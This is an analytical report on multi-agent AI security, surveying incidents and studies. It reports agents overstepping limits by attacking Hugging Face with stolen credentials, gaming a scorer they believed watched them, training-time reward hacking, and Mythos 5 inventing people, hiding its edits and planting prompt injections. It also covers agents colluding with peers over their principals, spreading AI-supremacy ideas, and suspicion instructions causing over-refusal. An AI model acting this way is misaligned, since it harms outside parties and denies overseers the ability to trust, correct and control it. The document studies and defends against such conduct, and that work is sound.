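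*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board within a week, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used stolen credentials and newly discovered flaws to run code on Hugging Face's production systems and download four private code repositories.

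False beliefs, deference to peers and excuses all contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents quickly worked out how to calculate their flags without solving the tasks. Their most consequential false belief was that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

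Nobody planted this belief, but the agent that founded the board passed it on to a successor, which organised hundreds of other agents around it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes this as cultural transmission and argues that there is a strong case for evolutionary dynamics among the agents. The transcripts show agents copying ideas, but evolution also requires some versions of an idea to spread better than others, which is harder to establish from one incident. Correcting the belief would probably have prevented the attack, but not the cheating.

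Agents also took orders from one another. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some assignments required an agent to risk its own task. One agent, asked to try to take down its own target program, reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent argued that it had nothing to lose and that the results would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against going ahead, but it decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it made the attempt.

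That plea meets the definition of an adversarial input, because an agent chose it to make another agent give up its assigned task. No malicious person was involved. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the effects of this training carried over to settings where the agents were supposed to work alone. The target also knew that the message came from a peer, so its deference was probably a learned habit rather than a mistake about who was speaking.

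Other agents knew they were doing wrong but justified continuing. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Few agents stopped because of their doubts. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

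It is tempting to conclude from the "peers doing it" remark that the group corrupted its members. The reasons the agents gave suggest a more limited role. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
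| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Peers seem to have given agents the opportunity to attack more often than the motive. Participation rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. These counts are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis and had taken part in the attack, might describe the agents too charitably.

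The group also sometimes restrained its members. One agent found email credentials on a hacked machine and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But the agents treated the board as an authority instead of the people in charge. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no agent alerted one.

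#### Whether the agents would normally have refused

Many of the Hugging Face attackers recognised that the attack was wrong and had read messages urging them on. Their behaviour is strong evidence for the ecosystem argument only if they would normally have refused, which is doubtful.

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the agents without several safeguards: the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, the usual system prompts and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. Anderson notes that OpenAI had also disabled monitoring systems and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Some security alarms still worked. Earlier activity by agents on the same server set one off on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

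In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding the production system prompt and surrounding software could cut a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products would do the same. The experiment also shows that a model's conduct can depend strongly on the text and tools around it, and in an ecosystem other agents write some of that text.

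The research model had also learned bad habits in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating and probing became more common as training went on. Pope has argued that the way to prevent such habits is to avoid rewarding bad actions. This case supports his argument, but it also shows that his advice is hard to follow when an AI finds loopholes its developers have missed.

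These agents are also clearly misaligned by Pope's own test, even if alignment does not require resistance to every possible attack, because they steered towards the messages that made their conduct worse. They usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and many were thrilled to discover it. Anderson says the agents may have been easy to influence because their peers' example justified what they were already doing.

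Carlsmith's framework helps explain how peers could still matter. He suggests that an AI's willingness to go rogue depends on how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the methods required, how much it fears failure and how much it wants the power at stake. An impossible task left these agents with no good legitimate option. Peers told some of them that they had nothing to lose and gave others an excuse for methods they had doubts about. Most of the agents only wanted to pass a test, so none of this required much ambition.

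OpenAI could measure the influence of peers by giving two groups of agents the same impossible tasks, letting only one group read the board, and comparing how many agents in each group attacked outside systems. The closest published comparison is the handover experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which agents that rarely started prohibited work often continued it when another agent had begun. That result supports the view that peers can change an agent's conduct, but it doesn't show how much they did so in this case.

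### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with a model from another company. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

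In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI systems to read them. Nobody had told it to deceive people or attack other AI systems, so this is direct evidence that an agent can write prompt injections on its own initiative, at least during a hacking exercise.

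AISI attributes this behaviour mainly to Mythos 5's persistence on a hard task, and does not report that anyone persuaded it to act this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by exceeding the task's limits, but in others it had the instructions it needed and still broke them. Agents can therefore misbehave badly without being attacked, and a developer who finds a harmful act in the logs should not assume that an outsider caused it.

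Whether the episode shows bad values depends partly on what the agent believed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. If it knew the maintainer was a real person and lied anyway, it was misaligned, but if it believed the maintainer was a character in a simulation, it was mistaken about a very important fact. Rerunning the challenge in a safe copy of the project, and giving the agent clear evidence that the people involved were real, would help to settle this.

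Other agents played a smaller part than in the OpenAI incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those agents had the same hard task, so they might have misbehaved even without the invitation.

### Goals that spread by persuasion

The best controlled evidence that agents can change one another's goals comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose agents began with ordinary coding tasks and no reason to cheat. In each trial, the researchers gave one of six agents an idea to promote and let it message the others. They counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own notes at the end.

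Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did not. Haiku is the most informative case because whales could distract it from its work but AI supremacy could not. An agent that abandons its task for whales has failed its principal, but this doesn't show that it would adopt a goal it should recognise as harmful.

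The Gemini agents did adopt one. They stopped their assigned work, set up scripts to keep their manifesto in place and discussed how to "purge" agents that had not joined. Their actions were usually less dramatic than their language. In 19 of 20 trials, no agent went as far as sending commands to the cloud system that hosted it.

In a separate experiment with a long chain of agents, many ideas became milder as each agent restated them in its own words. One version of AI supremacy ended up as a plan to sit idle until humans decided what they wanted. The researchers' search process found wording that avoided this by telling each agent to copy the text exactly. An agent's existing values can therefore weaken a harmful idea as the agent passes it on, but an attacker who searches for better wording can partly overcome this.

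The short warning made agents almost immune in these experiments, but it may work less well elsewhere because, as Anderson suggests, researchers may find it hard to invent ideas that would catch on among agents. For example, the OpenAI agents' shared belief about the scorer looked like useful technical advice rather than an ideology, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not have made them suspicious.

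In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues study a form of influence that would be even harder to notice. One agent's text can shift another's dispositions through subliminal associations, without openly arguing for anything. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, this can happen without either agent noticing. Anderson expects this kind of spread to be much harder to filter or monitor than an explicit message.

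*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) looks for similar gradual changes in ordinary interaction. It ran four models through more than 3,500 three-player games in which players could gain by betraying the group, and tracked 12 of the models' traits. These long, competitive games resemble commercial bargaining more than a message about whales does.

If influence like this proves strong, it will be a problem for Pope's reply, since an agent cannot steer away from an input it cannot recognise. The test of correcting the agent's beliefs would also miss it, because the agent might have no false beliefs. To detect it, a developer would have to give the agent the same moral and practical choices before and after it dealt with other agents, and check whether its answers had changed.

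## Defences that populations of agents develop

The channels that spread bad habits between agents can also spread caution. Human markets contain cheats, yet most people buy second-hand bikes safely because neighbours warn each other, sellers want to keep a good reputation, inspectors look for faults and courts punish fraud. If populations of agents develop similar protections, the sixth premise of the ecosystem argument, that nothing else cancels the pressure, is false.

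Agents have some advantages over people in defending against attacks. One warning can reach a whole platform in minutes, an automated tester doesn't get bored, and a developer who fixes a model fixes every copy the developer hosts. The protections can also work without stopping every attack, as long as they keep a × q, the chance in the daily model that an input compromises an agent, low and stable as attackers improve.

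### Warnings and norms

A few agents on the internal platform that Microsoft Research attacked became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it gradually began posting warnings about suspicious content. After the attacks set off a discussion, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents picked up the norms before encountering any of the attacks.

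The opposing case predicts this, but Microsoft Research gives no figure for how far the success rate fell. The refusals echo the manifesto's language, which suggests that it influenced them, though the agents might have refused more often anyway after the earlier attacks. Hiding the manifesto from half of the agents and repeating the attacks would test this.

The same forum also spread the false accusation that drew 299 comments. That accusation was a security warning, and many agents treated it as genuine. Heeding warnings therefore protects agents only if they can tell true warnings from false ones.

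Warnings also appear on Moltbook, where nobody was running an experiment. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* found that posts containing instructions drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts. But the sample has 7,173 posts with instructions and 5,712 comments on posts of all kinds, so at least a fifth of those posts got no reply. The study identified warnings by keywords and could not determine whether any agent had followed the instructions.

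*MoltNet* (2026) looked at how Moltbook's communities reacted to posts about a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. Of the 30 communities that discussed the scheme after it had invaded them, 21 produced at least one complaint, as did 30 of the 60 that discussed it without having been invaded. Agents evidently object to behaviour that breaks local norms, even when it happens elsewhere. But a community needed only one complaint to be counted, and complaining about unwanted posts is easier than recognising a disguised attack.

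The attack on Hugging Face is evidence to the contrary, since none of the agents involved alerted a human. Anderson suggests this may be because the agents that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat. The most active agents seem to determine which norms spread, so an initially cautious population may become more cautious, and a population of cheats may not correct itself.

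### A liar and a lone dissenter

To use warnings well, an agent has to work out whom to believe. Anthropic tested this by having a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions, and nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

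Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer Claude models recovered more of the gap between the two policies. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

The improvement is encouraging, but this liar was easy to catch because it followed a script. A cleverer liar would lie only about things no other scout could see, so the listener would have a single report and no contradiction to learn from.

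Agents should sometimes believe an unsupported report. In a second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent showed that the other was better. A group could succeed only if those agents spoke up and the rest listened. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing and weighing the information, not in understanding it.

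Making agents more sceptical would help them reject a liar's claims, but it would also make them more likely to reject a dissenter's true ones. Suppose an agent acts on a claim only if two sources support it. It will usually reject the liar's claims, but it will also reject a decisive fact that only one colleague knows. If it accepts claims from a single source, it will accept both. Requiring more sources also helps an attacker who can invent them, as happened with the three fake auditors on Microsoft's platform.

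A better rule would discount sources that others have caught in a contradiction, but still consider those that are merely alone in what they claim. Agents would have to remember who said what, and sources would have to keep the same identity across interactions. Mythos 5's results on both tests suggest that a capable model can learn something like this rule. But both tests took place within a single episode, and an agent has no history to consult when it meets a stranger.

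### The price of suspicion

Making agents suspicious has drawbacks even when it works. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. The paper tested four defences. Two were instructions in the system prompt. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to act against the spread of such messages. The other two defences, called "vaccines", gave agents false memories of safely handling a malicious message, either by refusing it or by refusing it and warning colleagues.

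They then measured how often agents with each defence accepted requests that were unusual but harmless. These are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
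| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less useful. In the worst case, the share of harmless requests that a version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 92% to 17%. The vaccines barely reduced this share, perhaps because an example shows an agent what an attack looks like, whereas a general instruction makes it suspicious of anything unusual.

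Whether the instruction to beware is worth using depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. By the figures in the table, it would prevent about one success for every ten attacks and make agents refuse about 350 of every 1,000 harmless requests. If one unusual request in 1,000 is an attack, agents would refuse roughly 3,300 harmless requests for each attack prevented. That is reasonable if the attack would cause an explosion, but not if it would only lead to the purchase of an overpriced bike.

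The experiment used one laboratory, 12 attack messages and models that are now old. Accepting odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it can show a loss of cooperation that a developer who counted only explosions would miss. Training can have hidden side effects too. Anthropic's attempt to make Claude more resistant to adversarial agents may have made it more dishonest.

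Another option is to assign one agent to watch for attacks and leave the rest trusting. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five simulated workplaces, including a travel agency and a small software company. In each run, one adversarial agent kept doing its job while trying to manipulate another agent into a harmful act. They then added a "guardian agent", which read the messages between the others and stopped the run if it detected an adversarial agent.

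The guardian cut the attack success rate by a relative 27% with GPT-4.1, 30% with Command-R, 55% with Llama 70B and 63% with Mistral. Traitors running on GPT-4.1 achieved about 76% of the harmful acts without a guardian, so they still achieved more than half with one. An act counted as achieved if any of the agents managed it in its turn as the traitor, so a single traitor would succeed less often.

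The guardian did not noticeably harm ordinary work. When no traitor was present, an AI judge gave plans an average of 3.67 out of 5 with a guardian and 3.56 without one. These scores are consistent with the laboratory results because they came from routine tasks, whereas Peigné and colleagues tested unusual requests, on which a suspicious agent is most likely to make mistakes.

A guardian is also a language model that reads the attacker's words, so an attacker can try to fool it as well. If it runs on the same model as the agents it watches, one trick may work on all of them, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor that follows agents one at a time misses attacks divided between several of them. A guardian that sees every message has a better chance of catching these attacks, but nobody sees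 all the messages when the agents belong to different companies.

Protection could also spread through a population the way an attack does. Wu et al. (2025), in *Cowpox*, distribute a "cure" sample that immunises agents before the attack reaches them, and prove that under their assumptions it makes the population more robust. However, such protection may reduce variety among agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) criticises an existing defence against infectious attacks for making agents' responses more alike, and agents that respond alike are more likely to fail together.

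### Markets with rules of entry

People can trust strangers partly because institutions do some of the checking for them. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building such institutions into the markets where agents trade. Their main concern is that many limited agents could together become as capable as one very powerful AI, but most of the measures would also apply to ordinary trades, such as the sale of a bike.

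An agent would first need a certificate showing that it met a minimum standard of resistance to attack, and it would have to renew the certificate as tests improved. It would also need a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. Its past conduct would determine how far others trusted it. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would deposit collateral, which would go to the victim or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Small taxes on messages would discourage agents from probing one another thousands of times, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity looked abnormal.

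This is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each part depends on something that is hard to supply.

Certification requires tests that predict how well an agent will resist new attacks, and fixed sets of old attacks don't predict this. It also requires buyers who care whether an agent is certified. Safety checks take time and computing power, so agents that skip them will be cheaper, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that these agents will drive out the ones that run the checks. They suggest that certified agents should be able to charge more, but concede that the risks are hard to price in advance.

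Stakes need a good chance of catching cheats. Suppose a cheat gains g, the market catches it with probability d, and a caught cheat loses both the gain and a stake s. Cheating stops paying when

> s > g × (1 − d) / d

If Celine's agent could gain $35 by tricking Rowan's agent into paying $100 instead of $65, and the market caught half of such tricks, a stake of just over $35 would be enough to deter it. If the market caught one in ten, the stake would have to exceed $315, several times the price of the bike, and honest sellers would have to put up the same amount.

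Reputation needs identities that are hard to fake. The clearest evidence comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, where anyone can open as many accounts as they like. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to May 2026. The scores met none of the four conditions they argue a trustworthy score must meet: measuring one thing on one scale, withstanding a minority of bad ratings, reflecting real dealings, and costing more to manipulate than the manipulation can earn.

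Even if the system capped ratings at 100, buying a good name would be cheap. An agent with n ratings that average m can reach a target average t by adding

> k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

fake ratings of 100, rounded up. A seller with 20 ratings averaging 80 would need another 20 to reach 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, that would cost about five cents. The typical agent had so few ratings that a single fake one was enough, at a cost of between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

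Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely members of coordinated groups because the same source had first funded their accounts. Some may be innocent, since unrelated customers of one exchange could share a source. But about 99% of the ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. After the researchers removed the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had none left.

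ERC-8004 lacks the link to a legal owner that Tomašev and colleagues want, so its failure supports their view that identity has to come first. That failure is much weaker evidence about marketplaces that verify their sellers. Verification is also risky, because whoever controls the register of identities can exclude competitors or protect favourites. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of capture an unsolved problem.

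A market can also limit losses to fake identities without finding out who controls them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) treats trust as a credit limit that one agent extends to another. A payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects buyer to seller, and it uses up part of each limit until the buyer reports that the transaction went well. Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to accounts that a cheat controls. The cheat can create thousands more accounts that vouch for one another, but honest agents' payments to any of them still draw on the same $20. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

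Like Rowan's payment limit, this protection holds even if the agent believes every lie it reads. It covers only money, so a cheat could still get Rowan's address from the agent. Approving a common payment also costs 4 to 21 cents, which is little compared with the price of a bike but a lot for the median agent on Base, which had received 70 cents in total.

### Who gains as both sides improve

AI strengthens attacks as well as defences. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found in 2019 that the effect of extra investment on the balance between attack and defence varies widely between technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more. It does identify one disadvantage for defenders such as hospitals and power companies, which, unlike attackers,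 need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it.

Automated testing can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's team of 45 agents found 266 software flaws. Anthropic also had agents work alone on a narrower part of the code. With about a quarter of the computing effort, they found 21 flaws, nine of which the team had missed. A defender can therefore find many flaws in a long search and still miss some that an attacker could find with a slightly different method.

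Layers of defence can offset the advantage attackers have from needing only one success. Suppose an attack has to pass three safeguards and has a 10% chance of passing each. If the safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A fourth safeguard makes it one in 10,000, so the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. But if any attack that passes one safeguard passes them all, the fourth adds no protection.

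Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, studies the contest between attackers and defenders mathematically. AI could let attackers make more attempts and more original ones. Originality matters because repeated attempts at the same idea are not independent chances to succeed. AI could also let defenders run more safeguards and set them to raise more alarms, since it can help sort out the false ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), citing Lohn, adds that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones.

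Speed matters as well as strength. Suppose attackers discover working attacks at random, at an average rate of r per day, and each attack works for T days before the developer fixes the weakness. The share of the time when at least one attack works is

> 1 − e^(−rT)

If two flaws are discovered each month and each takes a week to fix, the agent is vulnerable 37% of the time. If fixes take a day, the figure falls to 6%. If AI doubles the rate of discovery and halves the time to fix, the agent is vulnerable for the same share of the time, but the harm may still grow because faster attackers can reach more copies before the fix arrives.

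A developer who hosts a model can update every hosted copy at once, but not the copies that people run on their own machines, and a fix that blocks one message may not stop a reworded version. Older guarantees from computer science may not help much either. For example, some protocols let a network reach agreement even when some members are malicious, but *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) warns that such results often assume messages with fixed meanings, whereas language-model agents communicate in free text.

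Most of these defences are also based on past attacks. A seller who tricks buyers' agents every day produces complaints, bad ratings and examples for the developer to train on, so the sixth premise is probably false for easy, repeated attacks in a well-run market. But someone who finds a way to take over a company's payment agent can tell nobody, wait until the account holds a lot of money and use the method once. The premise seems much more plausible in that case, because no existing manifesto, rating or patch will cover the attack.

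## What standard of robustness deployed agents need

If someone could rob a company's payment agent once, without warning, the company needs more than a low average failure rate. Such an opponent can find inputs that ordinary traffic would almost never contain. The agent has to withstand the opponents it will meet, whose time, money and knowledge are limited, but not every possible input. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with specified tools.

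A robustness standard is also only worth meeting if the agent can still do its job. An agent can withstand every input and still be useless. For example, nobody can trick a purchasing agent into overpaying if it never buys anything.

### Four possible standards

Average-case testing can show that an agent rarely fails on inputs like those in the test. A tester runs the agent on a random sample of past traffic and counts the failures. If the agent handles n independent inputs without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 30,000 runs without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. This works well for mistakes that nobody is trying to cause, such as misreading a delivery date. It stops working when other parties adapt their inputs to the agent's behavior, because the sample no longer resembles the traffic.

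A stricter standard limits the attack success rate after a fixed number of adaptive attempts. A developer might promise that attackers who know the defence and see the agent's replies will break at most 0.1% of test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. To test this, the developer gives attackers that access to the whole agent, including its tools and filters. Supporting the 0.1% figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack, or 600,000 attempts. At $0.39 per attempt, the cost of Claude's review of one malicious code contribution, the test would cost $234,000.

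Even then, the result applies only to attackers like those tested. A new technique can suddenly raise the attack success rate, and an attacker who practises on a rented copy of the model can make far more than 200 attempts before contacting the target. A 0.1% ceiling also allows a few scenarios in which an attack always works.

Developers can instead try to make every successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Schroeder de Witt describes a formal version of this idea by Halpern and Pass, called a computational Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to a different algorithm, once computing costs are subtracted. If an agent meets this standard, a profit-seeking opponent does best by not attacking.

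A developer can estimate the cost of an attack by recording how much a red team spends before its first success, or by offering a public reward for a successful attack. If nobody claims a $50,000 reward for a year, finding an attack probably costs more than that, unless few people looked or someone found one and preferred to use it.

The attacker's gain is harder to estimate because it grows with the number of agents that the same attack works on. Spies and vandals may not care about profit. Manipulative phrases can also spread because sellers' agents copy whatever sells. Nobody pays to find these phrases, so the standard doesn't cover them.

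The strictest standard is a guarantee that no input in a stated set can cause a stated event. Trying inputs one by one can't establish this unless the set is small, so the developer needs a proof, or a design simple enough to check completely. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A guarantee can fail at either. The proof may rest on a false assumption about the hardware, or it may correctly establish that an agent never pays more than $70 when the danger is that it will reveal its user's address.

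It may be impossible to guarantee how a language model will respond to every possible text. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel to AI. Gödel showed that no consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement about arithmetic. NIST presents its proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. But such general limits usually still allow guarantees about particular simple programs. For example, an engineer can check that a payment system rejects every amount above $70, whatever the model outputs.

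### What a failure costs

Which standard an agent needs depends on how much damage a failure would do. The daily model covers only how often failures happen, using the number of inputs an agent reads (N), the share that are adversarial (a) and the chance that an adversarial input succeeds (q). If each success costs L on average, then

> expected daily loss = a × q × N × L

The table uses invented numbers to compare two agents. One does a person's shopping. When an attack succeeds, it overpays by $35, but the marketplace refunds the money four times out of five, so the average loss per successful attack is $7. The other agent works for a water company and can control its pumps.

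| | Shopping agent | Water company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs a day (N) | 200 | 200 |
| Adversarial share (a) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Chance of success (q) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.73 | 0.00073 |
| Loss per success (L) | $7 | $500 million |
| Expected loss a year | $5 | $365,000 |

Attacks on the water company's agent succeed a thousand times less often, but its expected loss is about 71,000 times as large. To bring that loss down to $5 a year through stronger safeguards alone, the developer would have to reduce q to about one in 70 million, which is too low for any practical amount of red-teaming to confirm.

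The shopping agent's user could tolerate much worse odds. If attackers improved and q rose tenfold, the expected loss would still be only about $51 a year, and the extra complaints would alert the developer.

For the water company, even the expected loss of $365,000 a year is misleading. In any given year, the company will almost certainly lose either nothing or $500 million, which it may be unable to pay, and its customers would suffer much of the harm. An agent that saves the company $1 million a year may therefore still be too risky to deploy.

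The company can't easily check the estimate either. The figures imply one successful attack in about 1,370 years. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the company would need about 4,100 years of operation without a successful attack, or one year with 4,100 similar agents that fail independently. Even that record would be of little use once someone targeted the company. If a skilled attacker sent 100 tailored messages, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%.

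### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, the developer can safely learn from the AI's failures by training it on the decisions that arise, instead of anticipating every difficult one. When the inputs change, the AI may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

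Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, D the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the AI's total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of

> ρ × D × √T

Because T grows faster than √T, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks over time, falling to a tenth after 100 times as many decisions. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for a simpler class of learning problems. Christiano expects roughly the same of neural networks but says this is difficult to prove.

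The limit is useful only if ρ × D, the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If the shopping agent makes five purchases between updates and can lose $35 on each, this damage is at most $175. The water company's agent could lose $500 million on a single decision, and retraining it afterwards would not reverse the loss.

Christiano's condition applies to all of an AI's decisions together, including those of its copies. If a trick reached a million shopping agents in one day and each made one bad purchase, their users would lose $35 million before the developer could respond. A marketplace that can afford to refund a few buyers a day might not be able to afford a million refunds. Errors that are low-stakes for each user can be high-stakes for the provider if an attack spreads faster than the developer can fix it.

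Small losses can also be dangerous if nobody notices them. Christiano warns that things could get worse in a thousand tiny steps, none of which humans understand. An agent that overpays by $2 on every purchase may never prompt a complaint, so its developer has nothing to retrain it on.

Stakes depend on the situation rather than the AI, so an operator can lower them without changing the model, for instance by limiting what the agent can spend or control.

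### Designing for a fooled model

An operator can arrange an agent's tools so that even a fooled model can't do grave harm. The operator then doesn't have to rely on the doubtful assumption that nobody can fool the model. Similarly, storing a hash instead of a password removes the need to assume that nobody can read the password file.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which make the database always treat that text as data. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far.

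David C instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to use ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement to limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have only tools that its operator would give to a stranger.

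The water company could let its agent read contractors' emails and plan maintenance, but have separate control software reject any pump setting outside a safe range. If this reduced the worst loss from $500 million to $50,000, the expected loss would fall from $365,000 to about $37 a year without any improvement in the model. Engineers could also check that the control software rejects every unsafe setting, which would give a guarantee over all inputs for a small program, though not for the language model.

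Monitoring can help by limiting the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a chance d of triggering an alarm that stops the attacker for good. If attempts are independent,

> chance of success before an alarm = q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

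With q at 1% and d at 10%, an attacker's chance of success is about 9%. With unlimited attempts and no monitoring, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. But if a monitored attacker can start again under a new identity after each alarm, five identities raise the chance from about 9% to 38%.

#### Where this approach runs out

An agent needs some authority to be useful. If Rowan applied the rule about privileges literally, the agent couldn't buy Celine's bike. After reading Celine's message, it would have only Celine's privileges, and Celine isn't allowed to spend Rowan's money. Rowan has to make an exception for the purchase, and a dishonest seller can try to exploit that exception.

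Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security chiefs are struggling to stop agents with excessive privileges from causing unintended harm. Asking a human to approve each action is safer in principle, but checking 200 actions a day at a minute each would take more than three hours. Many people would soon start approving actions without reading them.

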